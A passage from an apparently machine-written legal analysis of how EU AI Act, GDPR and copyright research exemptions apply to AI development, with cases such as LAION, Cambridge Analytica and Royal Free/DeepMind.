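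The rules on testing have applied since 2 August 2026, but the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply to triage until December 2027. A hospital that starts its pilot today could therefore argue that it does not yet have a high-risk system to test. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) cautions against assuming that the postponement covers the whole chapter on sandboxes and testing, and advises checking the dates for each system.

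The hospital's researchers publish a paper and upload the code, the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and a web page where anyone can try the model. The exemption probably ends for that version, because a free upload can count as placing on the market, and the web page makes it hard to argue that the hospital has published only a model and not a working system. The hospital would reply that it was sharing research and not doing business, which is a better argument if it plans no sale. Work on the next, unreleased version should still be exempt, although the Act does not explain how to tell one version from the next.

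When a spin-off company licenses the model and sells it to other hospitals, the exemption ends and the company becomes a provider with full duties. The date of the first sale determines when those duties begin. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly, and neither do later copies of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Until the end of 2027, the spin-off may therefore gain more by selling early than by prolonging its pilot.

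### The complaint that the exemption is too narrow

The fourth step, which is routine for AI researchers, is the one that worries Wernick and Meding. Major conferences encourage authors to publish code and models so that others can check the results. Wernick and Meding argue that researchers who follow this practice may end an exemption they did not know they were relying on.

The paper describes several ways this could happen. A team uploads a model to a repository such as GitHub or Hugging Face, and people in the EU can download it. A team puts a demonstration on a website, which turns the model into a system. A company's research unit publishes an early version of something the company might sell one day, and the Act then applies to the whole project before there is a product, even though the company intended to comply at launch. Researchers who only study a banned system that somebody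 else built could be liable as its users. The Act can also apply to researchers outside Europe. The International Conference on Machine Learning, where the paper appeared, now makes compliance with the AI Act part of its research ethics rules.

The duties would be heavy for a professor with a small grant. A high-risk system needs a risk management process throughout its life, so the team would have to maintain that process long after the paper came out and the doctoral student left.

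All this depends mostly on what "commercial activity" means. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules, whether a supply is commercial is decided case by case, based on how regular it is, what is supplied and what the supplier intends. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not count as commercial. An academic who posts a model once, for free, seems closer to a hobbyist than to a software company. Wernick and Meding prefer to read "commercial" as including professional work generally. They argue that many high-risk systems belong to public bodies, which would escape the Act under a narrow reading.

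That argument seems mistaken. A public authority that uses its own system to decide on benefits puts it into service, and the definition of putting into service does not mention commercial activity. Under a narrow reading of "commercial", the Act would therefore still cover the authority and would exclude only the academic who uploads a file. The better argument for the wide reading is the open-source exemption, which suggests that legislators thought free releases would often fall under the Act. But companies also publish open models, often for business reasons, so the exemption would still have a use even if most academic uploads are not commercial. The risk to an academic with no commercial partner looks smaller than the paper implies, but the risk to company laboratories and university projects with a licensing deal is real.

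### What the open-source exemption repairs

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. This solves the problem for most academic software, whatever "commercial activity" means. A linguist's parser or a model that sorts photographs of galaxies can go online without any duties under the Act.

The Act's open-source exemption does not cover banned systems, high-risk systems or those with transparency duties, such as chatbots and image generators. A hospital's triage model, for example, does not qualify. Providers of open-source general-purpose models are excused from some documentation but still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, and models with systemic risk get no relief. Researchers also have to choose a suitable licence, and Wernick and Meding cite studies that found frequent licensing mistakes on GitHub.

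A team that tries to prevent misuse by restricting its general-purpose model to scientific use would lose the open-source exemption, because such a model does not count as open source under the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines do seem to allow narrower restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights.

Wernick and Meding suggest three ways to read the Act more leniently. Researchers could publish only weights, since the high-risk duties apply to systems and not to models. They could state that the intended purpose is scientific research and label the upload as a "pre-compliant" publication. Or they could rely on licence terms that limit its use. Wernick and Meding accept that none of these gives certainty, and companies could use the second as easily as universities. A firm could put a nearly finished product online with a research label, let thousands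 of people use it and collect what it learns. Wernick and Meding do say that accommodations for academics should not help commercial providers avoid their duties, and that the label fails where the risks are obvious. A rule based on how the publisher benefits from the use, and not only on the label, would be harder to exploit.

They concede that universities are unlikely to face enforcement. Their more plausible worry is that university lawyers, who cannot be sure of this, will tell researchers not to publish.

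### Long betas and pilots

Companies often release software as a "beta", a version they present as unfinished. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this label doesn't affect whether the software is on the market. A hiring tool released as a public beta is therefore already on the market.

The exemption is weakest for closed pilots with a few chosen customers, which can be real tests or early sales. A hospital chain that runs a vendor's model in two clinics for a year, pays a "participation fee" and plans its staffing around the results looks like a customer. The vendor would call it a testing partner, and Article 60 allows tests in partnership with the organisations that will use the system. The Act takes a system's intended purpose from the vendor's own documents, so a vendor might also say that it has not settled on one yet.

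A single test under Article 60 can last at most a year, but the article does not expressly rule out a fresh test of a new version, so a vendor that updates its model every few months could move from one testing plan to the next. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, by Meszaros and colleagues, also lists hypothetical ways a developer might avoid the testing rules altogether: running the system abroad, feeding live data into what is nominally a simulation, splitting a model across several systems, or silently capturing data on site. Running the system abroad is less likely to work than it seems, because the Act can apply to systems abroad that affect people in the EU.

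The consent requirement is probably the best defence against a vendor running a pilot indefinitely. A vendor cannot run a business at scale if it needs consent from every person the system assesses and must let them withdraw at any time. Consent must also be freely given. A job applicant who fears losing the interview by refusing can hardly consent freely, so an authority would have good reason to reject a long pilot of a hiring tool. Under Article 76, authorities can also suspend or end a test that breaks the conditions.

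The Act's list of infringements with fines of up to €15 million does not include the testing rules, so for most companies the penalty for breaking those rules depends on national law. Under the amendment, the AI Office can fine any infringement, listed or not, that involves a system it supervises. These systems include most of those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

A dubious pilot may get through most easily at the approval stage. Legislators said they postponed the high-risk duties partly because member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Where national law treats an authority's silence as approval, an understaffed authority can allow a year of testing on the public, including the extension, without anyone reading the plan.

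## Research privileges in data protection law

The GDPR applies to AI development, even where the AI Act does not, if the training data include information about identifiable people, as text from the web almost always does. It places duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and relaxes some of these duties when the purpose is scientific research. Every use of personal data needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. A company is most likely to rely on consent or a "legitimate interest", which is valid only if the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it.

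### The duties that research loosens

| GDPR article | Ordinary rule | Rule for research |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(b), reuse | A new purpose must be compatible with the one for which the controller collected the data | Research counts as compatible |
| 5(1)(e), storage | The controller may keep identifiable data only as long as the purpose requires | The controller may keep them longer for research |
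| 9(2)(j), sensitive data | The GDPR bans the use of data on health, religion, political opinions and similar matters, with exceptions | EU or national law may allow it for research |
| 14(5)(b), notice | A controller that obtains data from elsewhere must inform the people concerned | No individual notice if it is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research |
| 17(3)(d), erasure | People can have their data erased in certain cases | The controller may refuse if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it |
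| 21(6), objection | People can object to some uses of their data | The controller may continue if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest |

These privileges all depend on Article 89, which requires safeguards for the people in the data. In its guidelines, the EDPB says researchers should use anonymous data if that is enough for their purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. They may use data that directly identify people only where this is strictly necessary. Depending on the risk, they may also need independent ethical oversight or a secure computing environment.

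The rule on reuse probably most helps companies that hold a lot of customer data. Suppose a phone company has ten years of recorded customer service calls. Before using them to develop a new product, it would have to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, what its customers could expect and how the new use might affect them. To study how regional accents are changing, it could skip that test. It would still have to check that the study is lawful, but the EDPB notes that it can often rely on the same legal basis as for the original recording.

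The privilege covers only the research. If the phone company later wants to build a sales tool from the recordings, it has to justify that use separately. Article 89(4) likewise limits the further exceptions that national law may create. When a project serves research and another purpose at once, they apply only to the research. Under the AI Act's "sole purpose" requirement, by contrast, a second purpose ends the exemption altogether.

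Two of the other privileges are narrower than they look. Article 9(2)(j) allows the use of sensitive data for research only where an EU or national law permits it. The EDPB writes that without such a law, researchers can ask for explicit consent or, in some cases, use data that people have clearly made public themselves, for instance on social media. The exception in Article 14 from the duty to notify people applies only to data obtained from someone other than the person concerned, so it can help a company that collects web pages but not one that reuses its own customers' conversations.

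A private company might be able to refuse people who exercise their right to object, because the EDPB accepts that a controller's legitimate interest can coincide with a public interest.

The GDPR also requires more proof than Article 2(6) of the AI Act does. A controller that relies on a research privilege must be able to show that its purpose is scientific research, and the authorities can request this evidence at any time.

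### The six factors

The GDPR does not define scientific research. Recital 159 is the one that asks for a broad interpretation, and besides technological development and privately funded work it names demonstration, fundamental research and applied research. The EDPB accepts this but adds that the concept "may not be stretched beyond its common meaning". In its Guidelines 1/2026, which it adopted for public consultation on 15 April 2026, it proposes six factors for deciding whether work is genuinely scientific:

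- The work follows a methodical and systematic approach, for example a research plan with a hypothesis. Exploratory work may have a stated objective instead.
- It meets the ethical standards of its field, including respect for people's autonomy and the idea of consent to take part in research.
- It aims at verifiable results and is open to criticism, normally through peer review. The team shares its results sooner or later, though it may protect trade secrets and intellectual property.
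- The researchers are independent. They choose their questions and methods, are free to publish, and have academic qualifications or proven experience, or work under somebody who does.
- The work aims to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, but it may also serve commercial interests.
- It has the potential to contribute to scientific knowledge or to apply existing knowledge in new ways.

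Work that meets all six factors can be presumed to be scientific research. Work that misses one or more can still qualify, but the controller, which may be a company, has to explain why it should. The controller's case is stronger the more factors the work meets.

One objection is that the factors are stricter than the law. Privacy Next's *Response to public consultation on draft guidelines 01/2026* stresses the broad, simple wording of recital 159 and treats it as the clearest evidence of the legislature's intent. The recital names kinds of research but doesn't explain what makes an activity research, so the EDPB had a gap to fill. The objection is strongest against the factor of independence, because recital 159 includes applied and privately funded research, where an employer often sets the question and decides what the staff may publish.

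### Three examples from the EDPB

The EDPB illustrates the factors with a drug company, an AI start-up and a retailer.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concludes that a drug company's clinical trial of a medicine for a rare disease is scientific research. The company wants to sell the medicine, but the trial should also improve knowledge of the disease and help patients. Qualified researchers carry it out under a plan that an ethics committee reviews, and they will publish the results in a journal. Under the GDPR, work on a product can therefore be scientific if researchers do it in a scientific way, whereas the AI Act's legislators set research aimed at a product apart from scientific research.

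The EDPB gives the example of a start-up, GSPM AI, that develops generative AI and wants to study bias in such models. It applies for a grant from a foundation that requires established methods, ethical review and public results. It forms a joint group with a university faculty, submits the project to the university's ethics board and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The project counts as scientific research, and GSPM AI may use the results commercially.

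A retailer studies its online sales data to learn which groups of customers buy what and how often they return, so that it can plan its marketing. Its own marketing staff do the work, nobody outside reviews it or sees the results, and it adds nothing to science. The EDPB finds that the work meets none of the factors for scientific research.

These cases are easy because the start-up has a university partner, an outside funder and a published paper, while the retailer has none of these. Most research inside AI companies falls between the two.

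### A company that trains a commercial language model

A company that trains a large language model on web pages and its users' conversations, and plans to sell access to the model, would easily meet two of the factors. Its engineers work systematically, with planned experiments and careful measurements, and a new model very likely applies existing knowledge in new ways.

The other four are harder. People whose posts are in the training data did not agree to take part in research, and the company might struggle to show that it follows the ethical standards of any research field unless it submits the project to outside review. It may publish test results but keep its data and training methods secret. The EDPB accepts trade secrets as a reason to limit access, but other scientists can hardly check its conclusions without knowing how the company reached them.

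Independence is doubtful too. The researchers are highly qualified, but managers decide what the model is for, when it must be ready and what the staff may publish. A secret training method also does little for society's general knowledge. The company could argue that a capable model adds to everybody's wellbeing, but makers of other useful products could say the same.

The AI company therefore could not rely on the presumption, and an authority would probably reject its claim for the training run as a whole. The company might reply that a drug trial is just as commercial and that managers also set its goals and deadlines. But the drug company in the example has a reviewed research plan, an ethics committee and a commitment to publish, while a company that trains a language model may have none of these. An AI company that adopted all three for a training run would have a much better case.

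A company would have a stronger case if it claimed the privileges only for particular studies, such as an investigation of why models repeat private details from their training data. The privileges would also cover some preparatory work, since the EDPB accepts that extracting, filtering and sorting data can count as research if these steps have a clear scientific objective. The company could try to describe all its data collection this way, but that argument fails if it uses the data mainly to train a product.

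Keeping the research separate from the product is difficult in practice, because the two often share data and sometimes a model. The Council acknowledges in its draft amendments to the GDPR that a model may retain personal data from its training. If a company sells a model it first trained for a study, some of that data may go with it.

### How the proposed definition changed

The EDPB's guidelines do not bind the courts. In November 2025, the Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR itself. The proposal is in the data protection part of the Digital Omnibus, which is still under negotiation, unlike the part on AI.

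Wyber reproduces the Commission's wording for a new Article 4(38), which covers "any research which can also support innovation", including technological development and demonstration. The research must contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways, aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. Under this wording, a commercial interest does not disqualify research.

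This definition is partly circular, since it defines research as "any research", and it does not require independence, a systematic method or public results. The company with the language model would have a much better claim under this definition than under the EDPB's six factors. According to the law firm William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, the proposal would also confirm that reuse for research is automatically compatible with the original purpose.

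The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on 11 February 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, they supported a single definition but wanted it to be more precise. They asked the legislators to specify that research follows a systematic method, that researchers work independently and that the results are transparent and verifiable.

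The Council of the EU at first went further and dropped the definition. In its place, the Council's draft of 20 February 2026 had only a recital listing elements to consider, such as a methodical and systematic approach. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), along with the removal of several other changes to the GDPR.

The definition returned in April. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note dated 17 April, the presidency explained that several governments had asked for one. It had drawn on their contributions and on the EDPB's guidelines, then two days old. The guidelines had adopted some of the Commission's wording on general knowledge, wellbeing and commercial interests.

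The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, contains the resulting definition of scientific research. The research must be conducted "in an autonomous and independent manner" and aim to contribute to general knowledge and wellbeing. It must also generate new scientific knowledge or complement existing knowledge, follow a systematic approach and the standards of its field, including ethical ones, and produce "verifiable and transparent results".

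These requirements resemble the EDPB's factors, but a project can lack one of those factors and still count as research, whereas the Council's definition requires every element. Read strictly, the definition would exclude the language model company solely because it lacks independence. It could also exclude some good science, since a sound experiment may produce no new knowledge.

The June draft seems to move the Commission's sentence about commercial interest from the definition to a recital. The Council writes there that the outcome of research may "aim to further commercial or private interests", and that private companies may commission and carry out research. It also accepts trade secrets as a legitimate reason for limiting access to results. The definition does not exclude commercial research, so the recital would clarify the article without contradicting it. A company would still have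 to show case by case, from the "objective characteristics" of its work, that the work is research.

The member states agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (ST 14756/26). The definition seems to have survived, because Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, commented on it a month later. In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, Science Europe welcomed the progress in the Council's text but asked that the definition also recognise basic, exploratory and reproducibility research. It wants the law to define research by its nature and methods, not by its expected contribution to innovation. This test would also help prevent loopholes, because a company can promise innovation far more easily than it can change how it works.

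### The dispute in Parliament

The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects one in February 2027, and talks with the Council can start only after that. The political camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October, according to Stroebele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

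Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats lead the work on the file. Wyber reports that their joint draft of June 2026 left most of the Commission's definition in place, but that they then proposed opposing versions. Salla's follows the OECD's model for research and development, while Kaljurand's removes the sentence on commercial interest and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest.

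*Mission without definition no more?*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blogs, counts 22 amendments to the definition across four committees. Four of the amendments would delete it. Some proposals from Salla's group would drop the requirement that research benefit society. A Socialist amendment to the recitals would keep research "functionally separated from commercial monetization, tracking, or profiling activities".

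Wolters Kluwer finds broad agreement that commercial research can qualify. That is hard to reconcile with Kaljurand's amendment, unless she means only that the law need not mention commerce. The main disagreement seems to be about how close research can get to a product and still qualify.

The same disagreement appears in the amendments on AI. Some members want the definition to confirm that developing, training and testing AI systems can count as scientific research if it meets the general conditions. Others on the far left and far right want to exclude AI development. A third proposal would include it only before a system is placed on the market, adding a test of timing to the GDPR's test of purpose. This would give authorities a date to check, but it would also imply that work on a commercial model is scientific until its release, which is hard to sustain under the six factors.

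EU law already has a stricter limit that Parliament could adopt. Wolters Kluwer quotes a recital of the Data Governance Act, a 2022 law on sharing data, which excludes research by a company "with the aim of developing, enhancing or optimising products or services". That would clearly exclude the language model, but it would also exclude the EDPB's drug trial, whose purpose is to develop a medicine, so it's probably too strict for the GDPR. The Omnibus would repeal the Data Governance Act and merge its rules into another law, and this limit might disappear.

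Some members would prefer no definition because they fear that having one will weaken data protection. Wyber, writing for a group that represents researchers, universities and libraries, takes this concern seriously but argues that without a definition, courts and regulators would have to settle the boundary case by case. That uncertainty is a bigger problem for a university than for a large company, which can pay for legal advice and accept some risk.

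Business groups have mostly complained that the Council has weakened the reform. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) objects in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Omnibus has taken a step in completely the wrong direction. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, published in June 2026 on the pro-reform blog Truth on the Market, argues that the Council had moved much of what remained of the reform into recitals and future EDPB guidance, which are not binding law. This complaint does not apply to the definition of research, which went back into an article in April.

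### The UK's broader wording

The UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already defined scientific research in law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines it as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether it is publicly or privately funded and whether or not it is commercial.

A company therefore has to show only that a reasonable person could call its work scientific. It doesn't have to show that its researchers are independent, that it will share its results or that society will benefit. The language model company would have a fairly good case for its experiments with new training methods, and a weaker one for the final training run, which applies methods it has already tested. Even the retailer might claim to be doing research if it employed data scientists who tested hypotheses about shoppers, though a court could still decide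 that marketing analysis is not science.

The UK definition is easier to satisfy than the Council's, but it gives only the same kind of partial relief. A company still needs a lawful basis and must follow research safeguards, such as the ban on using personal data in a way likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. The main danger is that a company could call its work research in order to reuse customer data it collected for another purpose. The safeguards limit the harm to individuals, but they don't stop the company from using the data to improve its products.

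### AI training as a legitimate interest

A separate proposal in the Omnibus could make the research label much less important to AI companies. The Commission's proposed Article 88c would allow companies to rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, without getting consent or claiming that the work is research.

In April the Council presidency proposed dropping this article. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explained that the article would add nothing because data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest. It also reported concerns that the GDPR should stay neutral between technologies, and that the Commission's proposed unconditional right to object might be difficult to implement for AI models. By June a weaker version had returned as a recital, and in October the Council made it an article again,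 now numbered 88bis.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that many providers already rely on legitimate interest for training, and that the new article would settle a dispute over whether this is legal. The privacy organisation noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and argues that companies could use nearly all the personal data they have collected over decades, as long as the context is AI. Its founder, Max Schrems, expects the largest American technology companies to benefit most, since they have the most data.

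The article's effect would depend on whether companies must still weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use. In the June draft, the Council of the EU stated that they must, and that children's interests deserve particular attention. noyb reads the October article as assuming that a company's interest prevails. Rudl describes a milder rule, in which the ordinary Article 6 remains the legal basis and people keep a right to object. Even on Rudl's reading, an AI company would no longer need to argue that training can be a legitimate interest.

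The Omnibus would also add an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training by accident. In the June draft, a company must first try to keep such data out and must remove any it finds. If removal is impossible or takes a manifestly disproportionate effort, the company must prevent the data from appearing in the model's output or reaching third parties. This exception is more useful to a company training a model on web pages than the research privilege, which requires a law that permits the research.

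Research would keep some advantages. A lawful basis does not by itself make a new purpose compatible with the old one, so a company that wants to train on old customer conversations might still have to pass the compatibility test that research avoids. The right to refuse erasure and the exception that lets a controller continue despite an objection, for the sake of a public interest, apply only to research. In the June draft, the Council also proposed exempting research from the notice requirement when a controller reuses data it collected directly from people, which would help a company that wants to study its own users' conversations.

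The research label would therefore matter most to companies with large stores of old user data, and little to those that train mainly on public web pages. But Parliament could still reject the AI article and accept a broad definition of research, which would give AI companies a stronger reason to describe training as science and leave the authorities with fewer legal grounds to object.

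## How research data and models pass to companies

When a university or non-profit passes data or a model from exempt research to a company, the company may get something it could not lawfully have made itself, or could have made only at greater cost.

How much the company gains depends on what the law regulates. Copyright applies each time somebody copies a photograph, so a company that copies it again needs its own permission. But an ethics committee's conditions usually bind only the researchers who applied for its approval.

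### Two exceptions for text and data mining

Text and data mining means using software to analyse digital text or data for patterns and other information. The software normally has to copy works to analyse them, which requires the rights holder's permission. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), on copyright in the digital single market, obliges member states to provide two exceptions to this requirement.

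| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Anybody, including companies |
| For what | Mining for scientific research | Any mining |
| Can rights holders opt out? | No | Yes |
| How long may copies be kept? | As long as research needs them, including to verify results | As long as the mining needs them |

Both exceptions require the user to have lawful access to the work. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that this includes access through subscriptions and to anything freely available online. A publisher cannot use contract terms to forbid mining under Article 3.

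Rights holders can refuse mining under Article 4 if they do so expressly, for instance in machine-readable form for works online. This lets them sell licences to companies. Article 3 has no opt-out because researchers often already pay for access, and the European Union's legislators worried that licence terms could still stop researchers from mining that material (recital 10). The legislators also expected any harm to rights holders to be minimal, because only research bodies can use the exception (recital 17). That assumption is weaker if companies routinely use the results.

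A research organisation must have scientific research as its primary goal, or teaching that includes research. It must also either work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. An ordinary company laboratory therefore does not qualify, although it could use the AI Act's research exemption. However, Quintais notes that the directive's recitals let research organisations rely on private partners and their technology to carry out the mining.

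The main safeguard against a company using a non-profit as a front is that an organisation does not qualify if a company with "decisive influence" over it, for example as a shareholder or member, gets preferential access to its results. Lexxion's *Research Organisations, their Primary Objectives and their Shareholders* discusses a similar rule in EU state aid law.

The copyright safeguard leaves a large gap because it applies only when a company both controls the research organisation and has preferential access to its results. It does not cover a company that pays for a dataset without controlling the organisation that makes it. A controlling company can also use the results if everyone else gets them on the same terms. Critics of the AI Act's research exemption want researchers to publish their results, but under copyright law publication makes it lawful for a controlling company to benefit.

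### The LAION case

LAION is a non-profit association in Hamburg that makes open datasets for AI research. Its largest, LAION-5B, contains 5.85 billion links to online images, each paired with a description. When LAION released the dataset in March 2022, it named Stability AI, Hugging Face and Doodlebot as sponsors. That August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on parts of the dataset.

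CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a court press release, describes how LAION made the dataset. LAION took links and descriptions from an existing American dataset and downloaded the images in the second half of 2021. Software checked whether each image matched its description, and LAION discarded the pairs that did not match well enough. The dataset contains the links and descriptions for the remaining images, but not the images.

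In April 2023 the stock photographer Robert Kneschke found "heaps" of his pictures in a LAION dataset, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). He asked LAION to remove them, and it replied that it held only links. Kneschke sued over one photograph. LAION had downloaded a preview of it from a picture agency whose website prohibited access by automated programs.

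The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It held that LAION had copied the photograph but could rely on Germany's version of Article 3 because its research was non-commercial. The court considered it irrelevant that companies use the dataset to train commercial models. Some LAION members did paid work for such companies, but in the court's view this did not make the companies' activities LAION's own. According to Quintais, the court suggested that LAION would probably have lost under Article 4 because the agency had opted out.

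The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and ruled that both exceptions applied. The judges held that checking whether a picture matches its description counts as mining, so they did not have to decide whether training a model does. They also took a stricter view of the opt-out. The agency had written its ban in ordinary language, and Kneschke had not shown that software could have read it in 2021.

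The appeal court found that making the dataset was applied research because it was a methodical, verifiable process aimed at future knowledge. It said that commercial use followed from LAION's open-source approach, which makes the results available to everyone. This seems right about LAION's own purpose, since a university does not become a business when a drug company reads its papers. But the reasoning makes it easy for companies to fund a non-profit and use its work, as long as the non-profit publishes everything.

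Copyright law still limits what companies gain from the dataset. Since it contains only links, a company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them again. LAION's exception does not cover those copies, so the company needs a licence or must rely on Article 4 and respect any valid opt-out. The dataset does save the company the work of finding and matching billions of images. In theory the photographer keeps a claim against the company, but has to discover that it used the picture before pursuing it.

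Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. According to AFP's *Datensatz für KI-Training* (2026), his lawyer argued that mining requires large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one image with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said that the court would have to refer any open question about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. The German court is due to announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

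The courts in the LAION case have not had to decide whether Article 4 lets companies train models, and opinions elsewhere differ. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 in a case about song lyrics. According to the headnotes in the Bavarian legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), the court held that the exception covers copying to create training data but not the training itself. Advocate General Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the EU's Court of Justice that the questions about training in that case were hypothetical, but his provisional view seems to be that Article 4 covers training. If the Munich court is right, a company would need a licence even where nobody has opted out, and an open dataset of links would be worth much less to it.

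### Is it data laundering?

The technologist Andy Baio popularised the term "data laundering" in a 2022 essay about AI companies that fund or use academic datasets. Besides Stable Diffusion, he discussed Make-A-Video, a video generator that Meta's researchers had trained partly on WebVid-10M. That dataset contains about ten million clips that Oxford researchers took from the website of the stock footage company Shutterstock. Baio complained that academics and non-profits collect material under rules meant for research, and that companies then benefit without having to answer for how it was collected.

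Others argue that passing research data and models to companies is ordinary knowledge transfer. Governments fund universities partly so that businesses will use the discoveries, and the EU treaties call for scientific knowledge to circulate freely. Open datasets also help start-ups and academics who could not collect their own.

Both descriptions fit some cases. Money laundering hides where money came from, whereas the sources of LAION's links and the sponsors of the work were public. The term "laundering" fits best when the company ends up with something it had no right to make. A company that downloads images from LAION's links still needs its own legal basis, so the term fits poorly there. It fits better if a university copies newspapers whose publishers have opted out of Article 4, trains a model on them under Article 3 and licenses the model to a company. If the model contains no copies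 of the articles, the company benefits from mining that the publishers had refused to let it do.

Researchers also have reason to want a clearer boundary, because legislators may narrow Article 3 for everybody if they come to see it as a way to supply AI companies with data. In its *Statement on the Importance of the Text and Data Mining Exception* (2026), ALLEA, the federation of European science academies, asked the EU to preserve Article 3 and not to conflate scientific mining with training generative AI. But that distinction is hard to apply when, as with LAION, the research consists of making training data.

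### Cambridge Analytica

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a Facebook app called "thisisyourdigitallife" that began as an academic research tool. In 2014 he moved it to his own company, Global Science Research, and changed its terms so that the company could sell the data. That June the company signed a contract to supply data on American voters to SCL, a group that included the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people installed the app and took a personality test. Facebook's settings at the time also gave the app their friends' data. Facebook estimated in April 2018 that up to 87 million people were affected.

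The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018, the most the law then allowed, for giving app developers access to people's data without clear enough consent. Facebook later dropped its appeal without admitting liability. The US Federal Trade Commission found in December 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived users, because the app had promised not to collect names or other identifying information.

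Kogan told a British parliamentary committee that the app's terms allowed the sale, so his defence rested on users' consent. The friends whose data the app collected had never seen those terms. The app's academic origins may have made Facebook and its users more trusting, but no research exemption made the transfer lawful.

In 2015 the university's ethics committee refused Kogan's request to use his company's data in academic research, but it had no authority over what the company sold. In 2018 the ICO recommended that universities examine the risks when their academics also handle personal data through private companies.

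### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals, signed an agreement with Google's AI company DeepMind. The trust then transferred partial records of about 1.6 million patients, covering five years, to DeepMind to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to signs of acute kidney injury. Streams used a standard NHS formula rather than AI.

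The trust argued that the transfer was for patients' direct care, for which British hospitals can rely on implied consent. It did not claim to be doing research. In February 2017 Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, an official who advises on patient confidentiality, rejected the direct-care argument because the trust had transferred the records to test the app rather than to treat patients. In July 2017 the ICO found that the trust had broken data protection law. It said patients would not have expected this use of their records, and it was not persuaded that a test needed 1.6 million of them.

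The trust would have faced stricter requirements if it had called the project research instead of care. In England, research on identifiable records without consent needs separate approval, normally after advice from a committee on confidentiality. The usual concern is the opposite, that companies will call a product research to escape the rules.

The ICO required the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project and commission an independent audit, but did not fine it, and Streams stayed in use. The ICO took no action against DeepMind, because under the agreement the trust was the controller and DeepMind only processed data on its behalf. A patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone affected, but the High Court dismissed the claim in 2023 and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. The claim failed partly because it had to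 treat 1.6 million people alike, whatever their records contained.

### Research-only licences

Researchers who foresee commercial use often release a dataset or model under a licence that forbids it. Gopi Krishnan Rajbahadur and colleagues reported in 2021 that a company would risk violating licences if it used five of six popular public datasets commercially. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites left out the licence for over 70% of them, and that more than half of the licences the sites did list were wrong.

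Licence terms also disappear as people build on one another's work. In 2025, James Jewitt and colleagues traced licences from datasets and models on Hugging Face to software on GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. That figure includes restrictions other than research-only clauses, and not every application is commercial. None of these studies measures how often companies train their products on research-only data, because companies rarely disclose what they train on.

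Some of this is probably carelessness. Yew and colleagues point out that the same team in an AI company may do both research and product work, so it already has the dataset it downloaded for an experiment when it starts on a product.

A licence can do little once a model has leaked, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta released it in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online. Meta sent takedown notices, but people who had downloaded the leaked weights had not accepted any terms.

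A licence can be enforced through copyright or contract. Copyright is the stronger basis because it binds everybody, and a US appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. But dataset makers seldom own the photographs or text they collected, so they can license only what they added, such as labels. Whether copyright protects a model's weights at all is doubtful, because a training process sets them rather than a human author. Without copyright, a licence is only a contract and binds only those who agreed to it. Universities have little reason to pay for a lawsuit against a large company over a free dataset.

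### What follows the data or model

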